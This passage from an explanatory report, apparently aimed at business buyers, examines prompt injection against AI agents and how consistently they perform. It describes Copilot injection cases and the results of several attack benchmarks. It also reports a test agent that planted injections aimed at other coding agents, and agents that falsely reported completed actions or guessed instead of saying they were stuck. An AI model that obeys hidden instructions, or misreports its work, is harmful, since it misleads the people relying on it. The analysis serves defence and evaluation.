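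When data leaks, the vendor can try to close the route it took. The Word case is harder to fix because the damage is in the document the employee asked for, and Copilot can't do its job without producing documents. Måløy advises customers to distrust every document from outside, check sources before using them, and review whatever Copilot has worked on. This is sound advice, but following it takes up some of the time Copilot was supposed to save.

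Måløy also found that hidden instructions in outside emails could get Copilot in Outlook to change meeting times in a daily summary and to put internal material into replies to the attacker. Microsoft has a fix for this flaw, but a company that hasn't heard of it could easily still be vulnerable because, according to iTnews, the fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting that flags outside senders.

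### Attacks outside research

All three Copilot flaws are known from researchers' demonstrations, but real people planted the hidden text in CVs for their own benefit. Similar injections appear on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding two other sources brought the total to about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages.

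Most of these injections were not attempts at crime. In the archive, website operators had put 81% of them on their own sites. Across all the sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. They were also mostly crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. When Khodayari and colleagues tried injections on 13 models summarising web pages, the models complied in at most 8% of tests, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its original structure. But the researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed a carefully disguised attack.

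Google ran a similar search for an April 2026 report and found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the growth may be from a very low base. Neither search covered private email or documents, the channels used in the Copilot cases, so they are weak evidence of what arrives in an accounts department's mailbox.

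Some attempts have a commercial motive. Microsoft reports "numerous real-world attempts" to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants, which would bias their later advice. A company that asked such an assistant to compare suppliers could make a biased decision even if no hostile document had entered its own systems. Proofpoint cites a scam page, found by the security group Unit 42, with hidden text meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

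In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. As part of this, it planted a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents. Willison quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

Organised crime seems to be at the stage of buying tools. Proofpoint found software on underground forums that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, from about $150 a month. Some samples were meant to extract a company's spreadsheets or financial data. But Proofpoint says that the vast majority of reports about prompt injection still come from research and speculation, and that criminals have turned to AI systems less than many security leaders expected. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks,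 so it has no obvious reason to play them down.

Neither Google nor Proofpoint identifies a company that lost money or data to a criminal's prompt injection. This is only weak evidence that no company has, because a well-made attack can be almost invisible to the victim. An employee who found halved figures in a report would probably blame a colleague or an ordinary model error.

Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google likewise thinks attackers consider whether a method is worth using. In its view, injections used to be difficult and gained attackers little, because even a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Both expect more attacks as companies give agents more to do.

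## How often attacks succeed, and what the rates mean for a buyer

Too few crimes are on record to show how easily an attacker could hijack a particular agent, so a company has to rely on tests, which the model's developer usually runs or pays for. Published attack success rates for one model, Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to over 90%. These rates can all be correct because the testers counted different things, used attackers of different strength, and gave the model different protections.

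### What testers count

In a typical test, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising a mailbox, and reads something that contains text planted by an attacker. The task, the agent's tools and the attacker's goal make up a scenario. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Testers can report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July, includes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000. But those successes were spread across 13 scenarios, so repeated attempts got through in almost a third of the 40. Other testers report the probability of at least one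 success within a set number of attempts, such as 15, which usually falls between the two.

The attacker's skill matters at least as much. Some tests use a fixed list of attacks, while others use adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed lists can be misleading. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Those defences are old, but Anthropic still cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed lists.

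Many current tests are somewhere between fixed and adaptive. Anthropic's coding test, for example, uses Shade, a program from the AI security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one. Its attacks are therefore well tuned to the scenarios but not to the model being tested.

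The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with reasoning turned on. The safeguards are software that scans incoming text. The browsing test used all of auto mode, which scans text and also blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
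| Coding, same attacker, later test | 200 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, July | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web, July | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The two later coding results come from Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker is a version of Shade that Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90% against the same model in the same 40 scenarios.

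Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a picture of the threats it expects. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent. This is a good argument for an agent that a company built for itself, but a weaker one for a product on general sale, because a fraudster can buy the same accounting package as the wholesaler and practise on it for as long as he likes.

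### Safeguards, fallbacks and type of task

The product determines whether a buyer should use the attack success rates with or without safeguards. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always scans incoming text, so the rate without safeguards does not apply to it. But a software firm that builds its own agent on a model may have only the model's own resistance to attacks, and should find out which protections come with the model.

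A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. When Anthropic's software flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and every success came from an answer by the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though those requests may have contained the milder attacks, since the software had not flagged them. Still, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would have got a much weaker model on about 64% of the requests in that test. Anthropic says it is working on the problem. The switch to the older model may also explain much of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68% in the table, because the later test was the first to include it.

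The success rate also depends on the type of task. On a benchmark that Gray Swan runs, attackers who had 15 attempts at Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through screenshots and clicks. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% when the agent worked through tools. If this holds more widely, the wholesaler would be safer connecting its agent directly to the accounting software than having it click through the windows, although the connection costs more to build.

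Turning off a model's reasoning to save tokens can make the model easier to hijack. In the later tests, 0.18% of attempts to hijack Opus 5 through a screen succeeded with reasoning on, and 3.57% succeeded with it off. Anthropic's July figures had shown no such difference because the runs labelled as having no reasoning had mistakenly used it.

Paying for a more capable model doesn't reliably increase resistance to attacks either. In the July browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and in 0.93% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

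### The fall in rates during 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. In the July tests of the same kind of task, the success rate per attempt was 7.14% for Opus 4.8, 0.54% for Opus 5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, or two successes in 2,800 attempts. The tests may not have been identical. Gray Swan also built its stronger attacker only for coding, so screen-operating agents might do worse against a similarly strong one. But even a rough comparison shows that the success rate fell greatly within a year.

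Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparisons between developers. The company holds public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It then selects attacks that worked on several models and runs them on models that were not in the competition. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers helped build the benchmark. Every attack tries to cause a harmful and irreversible action, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

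The version in the July system card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, only slightly below its predecessor's 20.8%. The best result outside Anthropic was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic points out that a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

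Gray Swan has since expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and on this version the attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts is 4.8%. The scenarios and attacks were different and the test now included fallbacks, but the model had not become weaker. A sales presentation therefore shouldn't compare rates from different versions. On the new version, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other models had rates between 24% and 53%.

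All these comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells one of the products and chose which benchmark to report. Its choice did make its results look less impressive, because it replaced an older benchmark on which its models were scoring close to the maximum. *GPT-Red* (2026), in which OpenAI introduces its own automated attacker, reports that OpenAI's latest models also score near the maximum on the commonly used tests. A near-perfect score on an old test may mean only that the test has become too easy.

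### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 models appear to resist injection much better than GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the German consultancy ctsd, indirect injections succeeded in 8.5% of test scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% against Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches its rate within 15 attempts on the expanded Gray Swan benchmark, so the GPT-6 Astra figure is probably from there too. OpenAI's October figures, reported in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), show that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Only the indirect figure matters much to the wholesaler, because its attackers will put their instructions in invoices.

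PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another AI security company, covers more of the newest models. PromptArmor starts from realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. The attacker gets five attempts. These are its results for successive models from five American developers:

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
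|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |

The Google comparison makes the newer model look slightly better than it should, because Flash models are Google's smaller ones. The list does not include GPT-6.2, which OpenAI introduced in November, so GPT-6 Astra is the nearest guide to it.

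Attack success rates have not fallen for every developer. The rate rose from 31.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0% for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a rate of 51.4%. Companies often consider such models because they are cheap or can run on the company's own computers, but these rates suggest that they are less resistant to injection.

The two benchmarks rank the models differently. Anthropic's models lead on Gray Swan's by a wide margin, but on PromptArmor's both Gemini 4 models did better than Fable 5.2. Chance could explain some of this. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, so those two could easily be level. Chance probably can't explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, whose margin of error is 2.2 points. More likely, each benchmark's attacks happen to exploit some models' weaknesses better than others'.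 PromptArmor also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, which may not be the setting a buyer would use.

A buyer can have some confidence in large differences that show up on both benchmarks, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. These figures alone are not a sound basis for choosing between the top four models.

### The Trajectory Labs test

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a direct comparison that Anthropic commissioned between its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

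Willison noted that none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 137 (19.03%) succeeded in Full Access mode, which lacks that review.

The test had some strengths beyond the hidden scenarios. Both agents used the same browser connection, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest level of reasoning while the Claude models ran at a lower setting. But Trajectory Labs supplied its own connection, so the test left out any protection built into the two companies' browser extensions. The test also used the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

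The attacks were also not adapted to these models or to auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The newer Claude models resisted nearly all of them even with the permission checks off and no extra safeguards. The average success rate in that setup was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks were therefore too weak to show how much protection auto mode adds. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon reported a way around auto mode that used no injected instruction.

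### What repeated attempts can and can't show

If every attempt has the same chance of success $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.6 on the screen-operating task, $p$ was 0.178. If every attempt had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding by the eighth attempt and a 95% chance by the fifteenth. By the 200th, success would be almost certain, with about a one in $10^{17}$ chance that every attempt had failed. Anthropic measured a success rate of only 78.6% within 200 attempts, so the attempts can't all have had the same chance.

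The likely reason is that scenarios differ. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, and there are $n$ scenarios, the average probability of success within $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The same average success rate per attempt can lead to very different results after many attempts. Suppose that 89% of attempts succeed in each of two scenarios, and none succeed in another eight. The average rate per attempt is 17.8%, as it was for Opus 4.6, but after 200 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only two of the ten. If the rate were 17.8% in every scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all ten. Opus 4.6 was between these extremes. Anthropic's later screen tests had 14 scenarios, and if the February test did too, its 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts means that attackers succeeded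 in 11 scenarios and failed on every attempt in the other three.

The same pattern appears in newer results. Single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

The wholesaler has one agent with one set of tools, so in effect it has one scenario, or a handful. Its agent may resist attacks indefinitely or fail on the second email, and the wholesaler can't tell which from the model's average rate. It would learn more from a modest test of its own agent than from more precise figures from the developer.

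A result of zero needs similar care. After $n$ independent attempts without a success, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When none of $n$ attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly $3/n$, or about 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the ten attempts in each Trajectory Labs scenario had the same task and the same goal, so they may have been little more than repeats of one experiment. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. Even if attacks always succeeded in one such scenario in 25, a random selection of 72 would have about a 5% chance of including none of those scenarios. The true bound is probably between 0.4% and 4%, and the evidence that scenarios differ so much suggests it is closer to 4%.

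Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. A better attacker could succeed far more often, as the jump to 90.93% in Anthropic's coding test shows.

This problem is extreme in the challenge that impressed Willison, in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret. Irarrázaval (2026) ran the challenge on his own assistant and describes it in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. If the emails are treated as independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.05% for that assistant and that secret. But they cover only one scenario among the things agents do. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and 17.8% of attempts against the same model succeeded when it operated a screen.

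The set-up also made the assistant harder to attack than a working one would be. It was instructed not to reply to emails, which would be impractical for a customer service agent. For a time it read the emails in batches, and after a few obvious attacks it treated all the emails that followed as suspect. Around the 500th email, it wrote that the volume suggested a security exercise.

A large number of attacks can also contain little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They used two automated attack tools against a small model and collected every attack that worked, 7,132 from one tool and 4,282 from the other. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried attacks that neither copy had seen.

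The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The numbers are small, and the researchers picked tasks on which the original model was weak, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. They attribute at least part of the difference to repetition, because a tool that finds a trick that works tends to reuse it in different words. When a supplier says its agent has withstood thousands of attacks, those attacks may therefore use only a few dozen tricks, and a buyer could reasonably ask how many different techniques there were.

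### When a low rate is still too high

Attackers succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts against Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark. That would be an excellent error rate for ordinary work. At that rate, the wholesaler's agent would make mistakes on ten invoices a month instead of 500.

The same rate is much less comforting for attacks, because attackers decide how many attempts to make and what to aim for. A fraudster who sent the wholesaler 1,000 emails, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. He could also send one email to each of 10,000 companies and expect about ten successes. Anthropic similarly notes that one email can cheaply reach a thousand inboxes. Because many companies use the same model, successes would probably cluster, with most emails working nowhere and an occasional one working at many companies on the same day.

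Prompt injection can be worth attempting even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a diverted payment brings a fraudster $50,000. An email with a 0.1% chance of success is then worth $50 to him, far more than it costs to send. The chance would have to fall to one in five million before the email was worth only a cent. Better models alone are unlikely to make the attempt unprofitable soon, but a company can reduce the potential gain today by limiting what the agent may pay.

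Anthropic argues that real attackers are worse off than those in its tests, because they don't know the details of the target's system and each further attempt makes detection more likely. Irarrázaval's challenge gives some support to the second point. Google suspended the assistant's email account for three days because of the flood of emails and the assistant's own rapid activity. But the risk of detection mainly protects a company against an attacker who keeps trying the same mailbox. If an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, each company receives only a single message that looks like ordinary mail.

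A more general reply is that companies already accept similar odds with phishing, the emails that trick employees into giving away passwords or money. Businesses know these emails will occasionally succeed, but they keep using email. They require a second signature on large payments, phone suppliers before changing their bank details, and accept occasional losses. By that standard, some of the rates from late 2026 may well be low enough.

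But businesses can tolerate phishing largely because of the second signature and the phone call, and they would like the agent to take over both jobs. If the wholesaler's agent reads the invoice, approves the new bank account and releases the money, one successful email is enough to cause the loss.

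## Why a good average score is not consistent accuracy

The wholesaler's agent would still make mistakes if attackers were kept out. It gets 95% of invoices completely right, and the 500 it gets wrong each month involve no fraud. How much trouble these errors cause depends partly on whether the agent fails on the same invoices every time or on different ones.

### Counting repeated attempts

Besides pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed, testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one does. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) links pass@k to whether a task can succeed through retries, and pass^k to whether success is reproducible. Pass@k suits work where a right answer is easy to recognise. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. An accounts department usually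 can't tell which of ten versions of a ledger entry is right without doing the work itself.

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, pass@k follows the same formula as repeated attacks, $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass^k is $p^k$. The two figures diverge quickly:

| Attempts | 95% agent: at least one success | 95% agent: all succeed | 70% agent: at least one success | 70% agent: all succeed |
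|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 35.8% | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.8% for an agent that fails three times in ten, so a buyer should ask what the percentage measures.

Testers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the usual estimate is the share of possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs has an average score of 83%, but its estimated pass^4 is 33%, because only a third of the possible selections of four runs leave out the failed one.

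Tasks differ in difficulty, as attack scenarios do, so pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of $p_i^k$, where $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$. Two agents with the same average accuracy of 95% can therefore have very different pass^20 scores. The score is 35.8% for an agent with a 95% chance of success on every invoice, and 95% for an agent that always gets the same 95% of invoices right and always fails on the rest.

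### Results on business tasks

τ-bench, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024, introduced pass^k to agent testing. An agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must leave the company's database in the right state. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop setting, it succeeded in all eight attempts on less than a quarter of the tasks. A year later, Salesforce researchers published CRMArena-Pro, a test of sales and customer service work. Leading agents completed about 58% of its tasks when all the information came in one message, and about 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions.

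These scores are far out of date, and early tests had flaws. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

A more current and much larger test comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a project with Microsoft. They wrote 507 tasks in online retail, travel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consultancy's IT and HR support. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the company's records. An attempt passed only if the right records changed and nothing else did. These are some of the results:

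| Model | Average over single attempts | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have about the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but completed few of them reliably.

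The table also shows that real failures are far from independent. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of succeeding on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, or about 241 tasks, and its failures were concentrated in the other 266.

These percentages don't predict a model's accuracy at a particular company. Opus 5 averaged 81% on the retail tasks but 50% on the travel bookings, and none of the models tested belongs to the latest generation (GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). The simulated customers were also language models, and their replies could differ between attempts, which caused some of the inconsistency. However, real customers also vary, and a customer service agent has to cope with that.

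A company that tests an agent only once can easily misjudge it. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, ran one agent three times on the same cases and got 62%, 69% and 76%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with 555 customer-management tasks, includes two extra rounds for this reason. In the first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks.

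### Failures that repeat

An agent that always fails on the same kind of invoice is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because a clerk can check only those invoices. Rabanser and colleagues add that the agent's developers can look for the cause.

But these advantages start only once someone has found the pattern. Until then, failures that repeat can be harder to notice, because running the task again doesn't expose them. Suppose the agent's errors are random and independent, and the wholesaler processes every invoice twice before paying. The two runs would disagree on about 950 of the 10,000 invoices, and both would be wrong on about 25. A clerk who checked the 950 would catch nearly all the errors, though the agent would use twice as many tokens. If the agent instead makes the same 500 mistakes on every run, the two runs would agree on every invoice, and comparing them would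 reveal none of the mistakes.

*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) tests one such method, which uses disagreement between repeated outputs to predict when an agent's command to a tool is likely to be wrong. The method improved results across several model families. It can't help much with the failures in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt.

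### Randomness, wording and unusual inputs

Some inconsistency comes from how models produce text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Developers can often make the software always take the most likely token by setting a value called the temperature to zero. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the provider allowed it, but the agents' results still varied. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is processing. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks. If an agent changes one word in a search, it can get different records and then do the rest of the job differently.

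Changes in wording can also make accuracy inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rephrase each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models still did well on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA, a test of open-ended research tasks. Their explanation is that an agent with few possible actions will probably choose the right one anyway, while one that is free to search the web may take a different approach. Surprisingly, nearly all the models recovered well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors.

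*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay accurate when a question is repeated and slightly changed. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 136 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and three variants of each. The variants changed names, order or layout but kept the same logic. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right all 16 times, in four runs of each of the four versions, the five averaged 86%. If the errors had been independent, the average would have been about 60%, so these failures were also concentrated in certain questions.

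Most failures involved just one of the four versions. Each of the 12 best models answered the other three versions correctly in every run in 61% to 85% of the groups where it failed at all. A company that tests an agent on one typical example of each task would miss many such cases. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three versions combined. A second model that checks the first may therefore repeat its mistake, even if the second model comes from another developer.

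Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday requests. People got 91% of the original questions right. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models were right all 16 times on 83% to 97% of the groups. An agent that reads invoices as text should therefore do better than one that reads scans and photographs.

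Reducing reasoning to save tokens can lower consistency much more than it lowers the average score. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on a single try fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, but its score for being right on all 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's scores did not fall, so a company has to test the setting on the model it uses.

Models get unusual inputs wrong partly because they tend to respond as if the input were the usual one. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with one altered condition. A model could make the same mistake with an invoice that follows a supplier's normal layout but has one changed term.

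A small difference in format can lead a model to give a wrong answer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested agents on 150 customer support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched another way. The tests date from late 2025, when even the best model failed about 40% of the tasks, but company records often contain inconsistencies like this.

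### Errors over twenty steps

The wholesaler's agent takes 20 steps on each invoice. Suppose that one wrong step spoils the invoice, and that each step has the same chance $s$ of being right, independently of the others. The share of invoices that are wholly right is then $s^{20}$, so for 95% of them to be right,

$$s = 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.9974$$

For 95% of invoices to be right, each step has to be right 99.74% of the time, which allows one mistake in about 390 steps. For 99.9% of invoices to be right, each step has to be right about 99.995% of the time, which allows one mistake in 20,000 steps. Cutting the wrong invoices from 500 a month to 10 therefore requires cutting the error rate per step to about one fiftieth of what it was. If each step were right 99% of the time, 18% of the invoices would be wrong.

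This calculation is popular with people who doubt that agents can do long jobs. It is a fair warning about high targets, but a poor forecast. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the calculation with what agents actually do. They work at Postman, whose software helps programmers connect systems to each other. They gave 19 models short jobs, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a figure, and also linked up to 20 such jobs in a chain. The models passed 92.9% of the single jobs. If failures were independent, they should have passed 41.4% of the 20-job chains, but they passed 74.4%. (The figure leaves out chains that no model ever passed. With those included, it is 60.9%.)

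Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a chain could pass despite a mistake in an early job that no later job depended on. Wan and colleagues think the rest of the gap is real. A model that handles the early part of a job usually handles the later part too, so failures cluster in certain jobs instead of spreading evenly.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Opus 5 issued about ten commands per attempt, and an average of 1.7 returned errors. It still completed two thirds of the attempts, so it probably recovered from many of those errors. In 96% of its failed attempts, the main problem was an error or an unsuccessful search that it had not corrected.

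The wholesaler therefore learns more by checking finished invoices than by testing each step and multiplying the success rates. It should also check what the agent reports at the end. In 77% of the failed 20-job chains, the agent put the systems into the right state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the simulated systems, so the share could be very different elsewhere.

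### Confident false statements

Agents rarely report their own failures. Li and colleagues describe a bank employee who asked an agent for permission to edit records that he could only read. The agent's command returned an error because he already had some kind of access. The agent still reported that it had updated his access, and nothing in its message would have made him doubt it.

Wan and colleagues gave their agents one command for asking a question and another for reporting that they were stuck. The agents used either command in only 7 of 219 failed chains of 20 jobs. On the chains that no model ever passed, they used one in 8 of 1,710 attempts, and in the rest they nearly always submitted a wrong answer.

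Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way developers train and grade models encourages them to guess when they don't know the answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average, so even a wild guess raises a model's expected score. Developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

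Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This is closer to the wholesaler's situation, where a wrong payment costs far more than a question to a clerk. Even APIFlow-Bench, whose designers discuss this problem, counts an agent that stops and asks as having failed, although it records such cases separately.

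If agents could identify the tasks they were likely to get wrong, a company could tolerate a fairly high error rate by sending those tasks to people. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the ratings match actual success rates on average, so an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination means that successes get higher ratings than failures.

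Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination is more useful for deciding what to check, but results are mixed. An agent that gives every invoice a confidence rating of 95 and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a clerk decide which invoices to check. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at picking out failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The practical difference can be large. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5% needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their cases, respectively, to reach the same target.

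The tone of an answer is not a reliable sign of its accuracy either. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right.

### When the supplier changes the model

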